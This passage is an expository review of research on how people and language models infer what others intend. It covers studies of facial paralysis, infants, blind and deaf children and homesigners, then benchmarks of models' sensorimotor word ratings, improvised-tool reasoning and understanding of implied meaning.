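Researchers have made the same argument about faces. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that usually paralyzes the whole face from birth. The participants took five difficult tests of recognizing expressions, including some that supporters of motor simulation had cited as needing it. Two of the 11 met the standard for typical performance on every test, scoring no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the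 average of 25 healthy, well-educated young adults. They also mixed up the same expressions as the healthy adults did. These two could move the corners of their mouths slightly, but not nearly enough to copy the expressions.

Nine of the 11 participants fell short on at least one test, so the study doesn't show that facial paralysis makes no difference. But Moebius syndrome often affects vision and thinking as well as the face, so the paralysis may not be the cause. In an earlier study by another team, five of six patients had trouble with expressions, and all five also had trouble recognizing whose face it was or with more basic visual tests. The two participants who did well on every test are enough to refute the claim that people *need* to imitate a face to read it. Imitation could still help.

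### Sticky mittens

The best evidence that a person's own actions matter comes from babies. At three months, infants swipe at objects but can't pick them up. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions* (2005), Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave some infants this age mittens with Velcro on the palms. The infants played for a few minutes with toys that stuck to the mittens.

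Each infant also watched an adult reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Once the infant got bored, the experimenters swapped the toys' positions. The adult then reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy, along the same path as before. Infants tend to look longer at events that seem new. The infants who had already played with the mittens looked longer when the adult reached for a different toy, which suggests they had seen the earlier reaches as aimed at a particular object. Infants who watched first and played afterward showed no such preference.

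In *Learning From Their Own Actions* (2014), Sarah Gerson and Woodward tested whether seeing toys stick to the mittens is enough to produce the effect. They gave the mittens to 30 three-month-olds and had another 30 watch somebody else use them. Only the infants who used the mittens themselves benefited. In a further study with 30 infants, the benefit didn't carry over to a new context, so a few minutes of practice seems to have taught them something quite specific.

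In their 2021 review, *The sticky mittens paradigm*, Lisanne van den Berg and Gustaf Gredebäck concluded that the evidence from this line of research was weaker than its reputation suggested and that researchers hadn't ruled out other explanations. For example, a few minutes of successful play might simply make a baby more interested in toys and hands.

There is also evidence that infants of this age understand something about goals without any training. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (2019), Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke tested 152 infants who couldn't yet grasp objects. When a person's touch changed an object, the infants looked longer if the hand had taken a needlessly roundabout path to it. They seemed to expect people to get what they want efficiently, which is the principle behind inverse planning. When the person merely picked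 the object up, the infants showed no strong preference. So grasping experience may help three-month-olds understand reaches whose purpose is hard to see, but a visible effect can make the purpose clear without that experience.

The infant studies show what a few minutes of practice changes at three months. They can't show that grasping is the only way to learn what reaching is for, and people born without hands still learn to recognize hand actions. Practice could speed up something that children would also learn later by watching.

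### Growing up without sight

Blind children can't see where people look, what they point at or how their faces change when they get what they wanted. Many psychologists therefore expected blindness to delay the development of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people.

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In the best-known version, a child is told that Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. Most children start to answer correctly, that she will look in the basket, between the ages of three and five. In a harder version, the second-order task, the child has to say what one person thinks another person thinks.

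Several early studies found that blind children passed false-belief tests years later than sighted children, but some of the tests may have been unfair to them. In one common test, a familiar container holds something unexpected, and a blind child may struggle to identify both by touch even if they understand false beliefs. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* (Pijnacker, Vervloed and Steenbergen, 2012) reports that when two researchers designed tasks that relied as little as possible on vision, blind children solved them by about age seven, a delay of at most two years.

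Of this research, Pijnacker, Vervloed and Steenbergen's own study comes closest to testing whether people can infer a speaker's intent. They played recorded stories to 24 visually impaired children and 24 sighted children, aged 6 to 13 and matched on age and verbal intelligence. In each of ten stories, a character said something that wasn't literally true, such as a white lie, a joke or a sarcastic remark, and the child had to explain why. The visually impaired children averaged 24.0 points out of 30 and the sighted children 23.7. The two groups also did equally well on false-belief stories. The visually impaired children's scores didn't depend on how much they could see.

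Most of these children had some sight, though, and only three were totally blind. An earlier study that used harder stories found that blind and profoundly visually impaired children gave fewer suitable explanations of what a speaker meant. Parents in Pijnacker and colleagues' study also reported that the visually impaired children had more trouble with nonverbal communication and with starting conversations appropriately.

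A larger, more recent study did find a delay. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested 60 sighted, 33 legally blind and 23 totally blind children aged seven to ten in China. The totally blind children could perceive light at most, while the legally blind children could see somewhat more. The researchers also measured verbal ability by asking the children to define words. The last row of the table shows younger sighted children from the same project, whom the researchers left out of their main comparison.

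| Children | Number | Average vocabulary score | First-order false belief (out of 4) | Second-order false belief (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, aged 7–10 | 60 | 51.1 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Legally blind, aged 7–10 | 33 | 34.4 | 3.85 | 3.09 |
| Totally blind, aged 7–10 | 23 | 33.9 | 3.17 | 2.30 |
| Sighted, aged 6 | 18 | 32.3 | 4.00 | 2.61 |

The blind children's vocabulary scores were far below those of sighted children their age, so the study doesn't cleanly separate the effects of blindness and language. Yang and colleagues tried to separate them statistically and found that totally blind children with weak verbal skills did much worse than sighted children on both kinds of task, while those with strong verbal skills did about as well. They concluded that language can compensate for missing sight.

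That may be right, but the statistics are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Every sighted child got full marks on the first-order tasks, so verbal ability couldn't have affected scores in that group. Weak verbal ability meant a score of about 31, roughly 20 points below the sighted average, and the sample had almost no sighted seven-to-ten-year-olds at that level to compare with the blind children. The sighted six-year-olds are a rough alternative, since their vocabulary was similar to the blind children's. Compared with them, the totally blind children were clearly behind on first-order tasks but only slightly behind on second-order beliefs, where the legally blind children were ahead. So language probably explains a good part of the delay, but not all of it.

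Whatever caused the delay, the blind children all got full marks by age eleven, compared with age eight for the sighted children. In a second study, Yang and colleagues gave 166 visually impaired children and adolescents stories in which somebody says something tactless without realizing it. Age and verbal ability predicted their scores, and adding the amount of sight they had didn't improve the prediction.

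The cause of a child's blindness may also matter. A 2014 study by Sander Begeer and colleagues found delays in children whose blindness came from neural abnormalities, such as damage to the optic tract, but not in those whose blindness came from the eye itself. Both groups lacked visual experience, so that couldn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues excluded children whose blindness resulted from brain injury, brain tumors, encephalitis or premature birth, and still found a delay. So neural causes are probably not the full explanation either.

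By adulthood, people born blind use the same brain regions as sighted people to think about other people's thoughts. They can still do worse in conversation because they have less information. Sak-Wernicka (2015), in *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, had actors perform 12 short dialogues on film and asked participants what a speaker intended, believed or felt. Nineteen blind adults, who heard only the soundtrack, got 51% of the answers right. Twenty sighted adults, who watched the film, got 62%.

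In one dialogue, a woman has bought a new single by Sting, and the man with her wants to hear it. After a short pause she says "Pull the tab!" because she has noticed that he can't get the CD open. Her meaning is much easier to work out for anyone who can see him struggling with the wrapper. Sak-Wernicka attributes blind people's difficulty to the missing visual information, not to any lack of ability, and suggests that live descriptions of what is happening would help them in such situations.

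That is a claim about access to the situation, and two further conditions could test it. If sighted people who only heard the soundtrack also scored about 51%, or if blind people improved to 62% once somebody described the scene, the lack of visual information would be the likely cause. The study included neither condition. The blind group also had somewhat less education, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. Still, the explanation is plausible, since sighted people have the same problem on the telephone.

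### Deaf children and the age at which they get a language

Deaf children can see people's faces, gestures and actions. Between 5% and 10% of them have deaf parents who sign, so they learn a language from birth. The rest have hearing parents, few of whom become fluent signers. Because both groups are deaf, researchers can compare them to study the effect of early access to language separately from the effect of deafness.

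*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews three decades of such comparisons. In an influential study, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave false-belief tasks to 26 deaf Australian children, aged ten and a half on average, and only 35% passed both. The two whose parents were deaf signers did well. In a follow-up with three tasks, 34 deaf children who had learned to sign late passed an average of 1.4, while 11 who had grown up with a signer at home passed an average of 2.7, about the same as hearing preschoolers. The two deaf groups didn't differ in age, nonverbal intelligence or current language skills as rated by their teachers. So deafness alone can't explain the difference, which seems to depend on when the children got access to conversation.

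Grammar may be one way language helps children understand false beliefs. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam bought the bread. Sentences like this, and ones that begin "Miriam thinks that...", can put a false statement inside a true one, which pictures can't easily do. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, followed 258 hearing children aged three to five for several months. By the end, understanding such sentences was the strongest direct predictor of passing false-belief tasks. Vocabulary and the ability to suppress an impulsive answer also contributed.

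Nicaragua had no established sign language until deaf children began creating one at a school in Managua around 1980. In one study, 10 of 11 deaf people who had started learning the language before age ten passed a false-belief task that used cartoons and thought bubbles, compared with 4 of 11 who had started after age twelve.

Some deaf Nicaraguans, known as homesigners, never learned Nicaraguan Sign Language and communicate with their hearing families through gestures they invented. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35 and compared them with six deaf adults who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

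To avoid telling stories, the researchers let participants experience a false belief themselves. A participant chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies, and then discovered that the four cookies were ceramic fakes. A newcomer who hadn't seen this then came in, and the participant could win a little money by correctly predicting that the newcomer would choose the plate with four. A second task used a matchbox that contained a key. The newcomer could be expected to match the box with a candle or a cigarette rather than a lock, because nothing on the outside showed that it held a key.

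None of the homesigners passed either task. They predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies and would match the matchbox with the lock, as if he knew what they knew. Other tests suggest that they had no general problem with memory or with other points of view. They knew what the experimenter could see from the other side of the table. They also knew that a face-down photograph would show the toy duck that was on the chair when the experimenter took the picture, even though a truck had since replaced the duck.

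Gagne and Coppola conclude that, without a shared language, a lifetime of watching people isn't enough to develop an understanding of false beliefs. The result is striking, but the comparison is weak because many of the Spanish speakers, who had heard language all their lives, also failed. Of the eight, four failed the cookie task and five failed the matchbox task. If the homesigners had the same 50% chance of passing the cookie task, all four would still fail about one time in 16. The signers did no better than the Spanish speakers: three of six passed the cookie task and one of six passed the matchbox task. Besides language, schooling and the strangeness of the tasks may affect performance.

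The experiment also depended on the homesigners' ability to infer intent. To ask which plate was best, the experimenter pointed at the participant, indicated the three plates, and gave a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down with a questioning look. This request left a lot unstated, but all four homesigners responded sensibly. Gagne and Coppola describe them as sociable people who communicate readily with family, friends and strangers. They can evidently work out what somebody wants from them, at least in simple cases, without any conventional language.

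This fits the order in which hearing children develop. By about 18 months, they understand that other people can want different things, years before they pass false-belief tasks. A helper can often infer what someone wants by assuming that the person sees the situation correctly, but that assumption fails when the person is mistaken. If someone asks for the milk "in the fridge" when it's on the counter, a literal-minded helper might come back with nothing, while a better one would realize that the person wants the milk and is wrong about where it is. Late access to language may mainly affect how people interpret requests based on a mistaken belief, although none of these studies tested that.

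Meristo and Surian point out that a child may also fail a false-belief task by misunderstanding the experimenter's question. "Where will Sally look?" can sound like a question about where Sally *should* look. A child with little experience of conversation might therefore understand Sally's belief but mistake the experimenter's intent. Some deaf children who fail the standard tasks can explain why a mistaken character acted as he did. Meristo and Surian also warn against treating the scores as a measure of overall social ability, because deaf children of hearing parents often score about the same as autistic children but communicate and form relationships much more easily than most autistic children do.

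Tests that track eye movements avoid the problem of misunderstood questions. In one, toddlers watched a cartoon cat chase a mouse that changed hiding places while the cat was away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat should expect the mouse, and none of the ten toddlers with hearing loss did. But other laboratories have often failed to replicate the infant research behind such tests, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this result.

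Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, looked for effects of delayed language access in the brain. Over four years, they recruited 12 deaf children who were fluent in American Sign Language but had first encountered it up to seven years late. The later the children had encountered it, the worse they did on questions about characters' thoughts and feelings, though not on the false-belief questions alone. In adults, one region on the right side of the brain responds mostly to stories about what people think. In the children with delayed access, it responded less selectively, much as it does in younger children who have had language for a similar number of years. This suggests that language does more than help children understand the test questions, but the sample was small.

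Training studies offer better evidence about causes. In one, deaf children aged 5 to 13 with hearing parents spent six weeks learning about thoughts using pictures of thought bubbles. Their average score on three false-belief questions rose from 1.15 to 2.08, while control groups barely improved. So at least some of what these children had missed could be taught quickly. They learned it partly through pictures, which suggests that they lacked explicit information about other people's thoughts and that speech isn't the only way to provide it.

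### What a missing sense can rule out

Every participant in these studies had a body and several working senses. People born without arms had seen others use their hands. Blind children had touched things, heard voices and moved around, and the homesigners could see. The studies can therefore show that people can infer intent without a particular source of experience, such as moving their own arms or seeing faces, but they can't show that it's possible without a body.

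Ostarek and Bottini (2021) argue in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that understanding a word or action without one kind of experience doesn't show that a person could understand it without any. Someone without arms might understand reaching by mentally simulating what it looks like, and a blind person might understand "glimmer" through some other experience of things that come and go. Ostarek and Bottini suggest studying things that only one sense can detect, because the other senses can't then fill in for it.

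Blind adults judge how similar verbs like "sparkle" and "stare" are in almost the same way as sighted adults do. But in another study, people born blind didn't seem to know which colors animals usually are. They have to learn this from what sighted people say, which is an unreliable guide. A blind person asked to order paint "the color of a flamingo" could understand what the speaker wants and still not know which paint to order. Language models trained only on text have to learn about color from the same kind of remarks.

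## Concept ratings and improvised tools: what models learn without sight or touch

Researchers can check how much a model has learned from such remarks by giving it the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 4,442 English words, including "flower" and "justice".

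### Rating words without a body

The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses (the usual five plus awareness of the inside of the body) and through actions of five body parts. Xu and colleagues asked the same questions of two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

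The researchers measured similarity in two ways. In the first, they took one feature at a time and ranked the words by the model's ratings, say from least to most smelly. They then ranked the words by a person's ratings and calculated how well the two orders agreed. As a benchmark, they calculated how well individual people agreed with each other. The table shows how often a model's agreement with people was not detectably worse than this benchmark.

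| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | Other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-4's successes included touch and actions of the hands and arms, which probably matter most for household requests. The benchmark is fairly easy, though, because one person's ratings are full of quirks, while a model that has learned from many people's writing may give ratings closer to the average.

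The second measure is based on how words relate to each other. It treats a word's six sensory ratings as the coordinates of a point, calculates the distance between every pair of words, and compares the model's distances with a person's. "Pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both smell. The decline varied by developer. For OpenAI's models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for nonsensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor features. For Google's models, it was about 0.23 lower for both. The weakness on motor features is therefore more consistent than the weakness on sensory ones.

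Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the motor result. People may not write much about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. More text could fix the first problem but not the second, and the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

They also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that go along with sight in people's ratings, such as how easy a word is to picture. A feature's link to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement on PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies keep most of the details secret. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength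 Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's visual ratings correlated with people's at 0.69, while those of GPT-4o, which handles images and sound, correlated at only 0.44.

### The same model with and without pictures

A fairer comparison is between a language model and a copy of it trained on images, because little else differs. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four such pairs on 1,400 multiple-choice questions, all in text. One question asks whether frying fish or steaming fish is louder. Another asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Training on images raised scores by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of all the models tested, got 69% right, and people got 86%.

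Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a text-only model, nearly matched people on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell (86% against 88%) but did much worse than they did on visual questions (53% against 85%). The model has none of these senses, so a missing sense can't explain the gap between its two scores. Many of the visual questions required working out what happens to a shape when someone folds, cuts or turns it, and models trained on images struggled with these too. Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor spatial reasoning.

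*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tested spatial reasoning more directly, by having models count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing. Models trained on images did well when they got the drawing, but when they got only the coordinates of its lines, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from. The researchers then trained a model to predict, from the coordinates alone, the internal state that the drawing would have produced, and its counting from text improved substantially. So learning from pictures can help a model reason about text, but the usual training doesn't produce this benefit.

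Image training seems to help with some written questions. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on images as well as text. They gave the models written descriptions of scenes and asked about the objects using broader words, such as whether a scene with a dog on a surfboard contained any mammals. The image-trained model did better in six pairs, although neither model saw a picture during the test. But when the researchers asked only whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well, and their internal organization of categories was nearly the same. Image training had apparently made the models better at applying category knowledge they already had.

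### Knowledge that a model doesn't use unless asked

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found a much larger difference between having knowledge and using it. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, a task people had done in an earlier study. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and bodily experience, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. The models gave far more verbal associations and far fewer emotions than people did.

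The researchers then checked whether the words that led people to mention emotions, for example, also led the models to mention them. No model's correlation with people was above 0.37, while two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better. But when the researchers named 14 dimensions, such as color, emotion and movement, and asked for ratings of 751 nouns on each, larger models did do better, and the best reached a correlation of 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89.

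The figure of 0.37 makes the models look worse than they are. The human ceiling of 0.97 compares group averages, which smooth out individual differences, so a single person would fall short of it too. There are also no wrong answers, so a model that associates "justice" with "law" and not with anger hasn't made a mistake. But the ratings had a similar human benchmark, and the models came much closer to it, so at least some of the difference between the two tasks is probably real.

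A rating question names the relevant property, but a request usually doesn't. Suppose someone holds out a hot pan and says "put this down somewhere". The helper has to consider how hot the pan is and whether plastic melts without being prompted. A model could answer both questions correctly if asked and still choose the plastic table. A test that names the property can therefore show that a model has the necessary common sense, but it will tend to overestimate how well the model follows instructions.

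### From leaf-filled sweaters to oven mitts

Improvised tools are a better test of this, because the model has to work out which property matters. The psychologist James Gibson called the actions an object makes possible for a particular agent its affordances. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) asked people to judge descriptions of objects in unfamiliar uses. A sweater stuffed with leaves can serve as a pillow, but one filled with water can't. People found these judgments very easy. Latent Semantic Analysis, an early program that represents a word's meaning by the contexts it appears in, couldn't tell the sensible uses from the silly ones. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that symbols with no link to perception or action can't capture the meaning of new situations.

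That conclusion was too strong. As Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Glenberg and Robertson deliberately chose sentences that would make the program fail, because it would rate both versions as equally related to the context. The experiment showed that people use information the program lacked, but a better program might still extract that information from text.

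Jones and colleagues repeated the test with newer text-only models and 18 of the original scenarios. In one, Erik dries his feet after wading in a lake, using either his shirt or his glasses. The older models, BERT and RoBERTa, didn't distinguish between the sensible and silly objects. GPT-3 gave the silly objects a lower probability, but this accounted for only about a third of the effect that the choice of object had on 123 people's ratings of how sensible the sentences were.

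Glenberg and Cameron Jones later argued in The Conversation that a model can't work out such uses without a humanlike body. GPT-3 had preferred a hairpin to a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun to a sandwich wrapper for covering someone's hair. GPT-4 got both right. Glenberg and Jones replied with a harder example, in which GPT-4 wrongly said that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with its bottom cut off. But GPT-4 had no body either, so a body can't explain its improvement on the earlier questions. The improvement might come from its training on images, its size, or having seen the examples before.

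Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado wrote 20 new problems for *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), so that models were less likely to have seen the answers. In one, you have to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mitts, using a balloon, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a beach towel. The towel is the right answer, but the lid and the hat are more closely associated with kitchens, so a model that relies on association will get it wrong. A hundred people averaged about 86% and GPT-3.5 about 39%, where guessing would get 25%. GPT-4o got about 74% when it had to answer at once and 85% when prompted to assess each object first. Most of the people said they had solved the problems by visualizing them. GPT-4o, which had trained on images but never handled objects, did about as well by writing out its reasoning.

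The improvement from 74% to 85% looks like another case of knowledge that a model has but doesn't always use. But prompts don't always help this much. In a preliminary experiment on 100 everyday problems, Qian, Ha and colleagues (*CreativityBench*, 2026) prompted GPT-4.1-mini to list the available tools, break them into parts and work out what each part could do. The feasibility of its solutions rose only from 3.44 to 3.52 on a five-point scale.

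Their main test is much harder than choosing one of four objects. In each of about 14,000 tasks, the model has to pick both the right object and the right part of it, such as the tip of a key for cutting open a sealed box. On average, ten models picked the right object 51% of the time, but the right object and part only 19% of the time. GPT-5.2 got 18%, even though it had produced the descriptions of what each part can do, the tasks and the official answers. It may often have failed to use what it had learned, or many tasks may have several good answers despite the researchers' attempts to filter these out. The main results include no human scores, which would help settle this.

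*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 image-trained models with pictures and includes human scores. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of the best models, got 18%, while people got between 81% and 85%. That model is now old, and the scoring counted only exact matches, but the difference is still too large to ignore. So at least one model without a body has matched people at choosing an improvised tool from a short list, but models have done much worse on tests that require more detail.

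### When a missing feature would change the answer

Most of the features that models rate inaccurately would not affect how to interpret a request. Following "put the flowers in water", for example, doesn't require knowing how much people experience flowers through torso movements. A gap in sensory or motor knowledge matters only when the goal depends on a physical property that differs among the available objects and that nobody has mentioned.

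Someone who asks "Could you bring the soup in something easier to hold?" might be thinking of heat, weight or grip. A paired test could ask a model to choose between a thin metal bowl and a mug with a handle, once with only those descriptions and once with the added sentence "the metal bowl gets too hot to touch". A model that chose the mug only with the added sentence would have either lacked that fact or failed to apply it. If it could state the fact when asked directly, the problem would be applying it. A model that chose the mug both times would not have needed the added sentence, whether it learned about hot metal from text or pictures.

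None of the studies above ran a test like this. Xu and colleagues collected ratings, not responses to requests, so nobody knows whether the words a model rates badly also cause it to misread instructions.

The affordance tests come closer, but they tell the model that Erik wants dry feet and ask it only to judge the means. A hearer inferring intent has to work out the goal from the request. If Erik wades out of the lake and says "throw me that shirt", a hearer who doesn't realize that a shirt can dry feet may assume he wants to get dressed, and offer him a clean one. In the inverse-planning formula, this hearer has assigned too low a likelihood to someone asking for a shirt when they want dry feet. Poor knowledge of affordances could therefore lead to a wrong guess about the goal as well as a poor choice of tool. Researchers could test this by describing the scene and the request, then asking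 what Erik wants.

Affordances also depend on the body using the object. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) asked vision-language models what robots with unhumanlike bodies could do with various objects. The models rarely credited a robot with an ability it lacked, but they often missed abilities it had, especially using an object as a tool in a new way. A robot that relied on such a model might correctly infer that Erik wants dry feet and still wrongly conclude that it has no way to help him.

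## Tests of implied meaning: hints, indirect requests and silent replies

Someone who says "throw me that shirt" is making an explicit request, but people also hint at what they want and turn requests down without saying no. To test whether language models can understand this, researchers describe a scene, quote what somebody says in it and ask what the speaker meant. Most of these tests are entirely in writing, so the model is told the situation but has to use its own common sense to interpret it.

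### A full bag of garbage

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compares models' answers with people's on a set of test items. In one item, Nate is about to go out when his wife points to a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" Models and people are asked what she might be trying to convey.

- *She wants Nate to take the garbage out.* This is the pragmatic answer, which identifies her intent.
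- *She wants to know Nate's plans.* This is the literal answer, which takes her question at face value.
- *She wants Nate to bring his friends over.* This is a distractor, loosely associated with the idea of going out.
- *She wants Nate to spend more time with the family.* This is also a distractor, meant to attract anyone who is matching words with the story.

A model that picks the literal answer has interpreted the sentence correctly but missed what the speaker meant, while one that picks a distractor may have missed both. To answer correctly, a hearer has to know that full garbage bags go outside and that someone on the way out can carry one. The story supplies everything else, including the pointing.

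The item is also weak because only the right answer mentions garbage, so a model could pick it by matching a word from the story. A paired version would catch this. If Nate had just come in from emptying the garbage and was reaching for his coat, the same question would probably be about his plans, although the story would still mention garbage.

### Two early studies

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, used a simpler test with two possible answers. In one item, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says "I have to work". For most models, the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the exchange followed by "which means no" or by "which means yes". Guessing would get 50% of the 600 items right, and people averaged 86%.

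Models that had only learned to predict text did little better than guessing. Even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), got 58%, or 69% after seeing five solved examples. Further training, known as fine-tuning, made a large difference only when each training example had its own instruction. Fine-tuning on conversations didn't help, nor did fine-tuning on collections of tasks where all the examples in a collection shared one instruction. The best OpenAI models trained with individual instructions got between 71% and 82% without any solved examples.

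The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model that differed only in this fine-tuning. Given five solved examples, the fine-tuned version scored 75% and the original 65%. The fine-tuned version also beat GPT-3, which was more than three times its size. Size still mattered within a family of models, as OpenAI's smallest fine-tuned model in one series scored 57% and its largest 72%.

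GPT-4 scored 86.5%, level with people, when the researchers prompted it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 had also been trained on images, but a text-only predecessor scored 84% with the same kind of prompting. In one exchange, somebody asks if there is a bus to the station and hears "You can't rely on it". GPT-4 interpreted this as "no" under all six wordings of the prompt, but when it wrote out its reasoning, it concluded under five of the six that there is a bus, though it may not be dependable.

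The models without fine-tuning are more like the octopus on the cable than chatbots are, so their low scores give some support to the view that chatbots succeed partly because of human instructions and ratings.

Hu and colleagues tested text-only models on seven phenomena, including indirect requests, white lies, irony and jokes, with a few dozen items for each. The larger models did well, in some cases nearly as well as people, and made similar mistakes. When they missed the intended meaning, they tended to choose the literal answer over the distractors. They had the most trouble with jokes, irony and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims, such as praising the coffee when asked about last night's companion.

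To test which clues the models were using, the researchers also removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, and much less for indirect requests and metaphors. Thirty people who took the shortened test showed the same pattern. This makes sense, because a father who says "it is so pleasant here" may well mean it unless his children are fighting in the back seat, but "I am getting cold" is a familiar hint almost anywhere. So, as with "could you", a high score on indirect requests may partly reflect knowledge of English conventions.

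In another version, the researchers shuffled the words of each story. The best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, which suggests they relied heavily on which words were present. Nobody gave the shuffled stories to people, so it isn't clear how much can be inferred from the words alone. Hu and colleagues left open whether the models had learned to represent what speakers think and want, or were using simpler cues.

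### Human-level scores, and some reasons for doubt

By 2026, a small text-only model could match people on both tests. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to Qwen3-14B, which has less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. It then scored 85.8% on Hu and colleagues' items, where people score 86.4%, and 86.5% on Ruis and colleagues' items, where people score 86.2%. These differences are well within the margin of error.

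The model trained on practice problems it had written itself, and learned to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. For example, if Nate's wife only wanted to know his plans, she would have had no reason to point to the bag. This comparison is close to working out the likelihood in the inverse-planning formula in words. The same training without the comparison helped less. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, likewise found that language models are good at suggesting alternative remarks and interpretations, but worse at judging them by the standards of linguistic theory.

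Park and colleagues also counted mistakes by type across the Qwen3 models they tested. After the training, cases in which a model missed the speaker's intent fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, but unsupported conclusions didn't become rarer. That could be a problem in an assistant that looks hard for hidden requests, because it may infer some that the user never made.

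The strongest models have little room to improve on these items. In *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash, which was also trained on images, averaged 97% across Hu and colleagues' seven phenomena. It got 86% on the yes-or-no items. People do no better on those, partly because some have more than one reasonable reading.

Both sets of items have been online for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. New items by Cao and colleagues offer a partial check. They cover jokes, irony and broken maxims, using dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* with the characters' names changed. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 99% on the old items of these three types and 87% on the new ones, while the text-only Qwen3-32B scored 75% and 51%. These drops would fit with the models having seen the old items, but the new ones may also be harder, because the dialogues are longer and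 sitcom writers try to be surprising. The scripts are online too, so the models may also have seen the new dialogue in training. The models were also more likely than people to take a remark literally.

Models can also get the right answer without using the remark. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, asked models whether an implied statement was true. The models often said it was, even when the researchers had hidden the remark or its context. For example, "They go golfing near their home" is a fair guess about people who golf, whatever they have just said. In terms of the inverse-planning formula, the model gets the answer from the prior and ignores the likelihood.

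In the same study, performance varied widely by kind of implicature. GPT-5.4, which accepts images but was given only text, matched people on sentences where "some" implies "not all" and on implied connections in newspaper articles. But on 50 implicatures from real conversations, the models did little or no better than chance.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also used Grice's observation that speakers can cancel an implicature, and compared responses before and after a cancellation. In one example, Bo asks Aya if he can help with anything, and she says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This suggests that Bo should buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have gotten around to it by now, Bo should no longer assume so. People's ratings of the implied statements fell clearly after such remarks. Models were worse at adjusting their ratings, especially in natural conversations.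 Even when the speaker explicitly denied what she had implied, the text-only Qwen3-32B did worse than people. An assistant with this weakness might buy drinks that are no longer needed.

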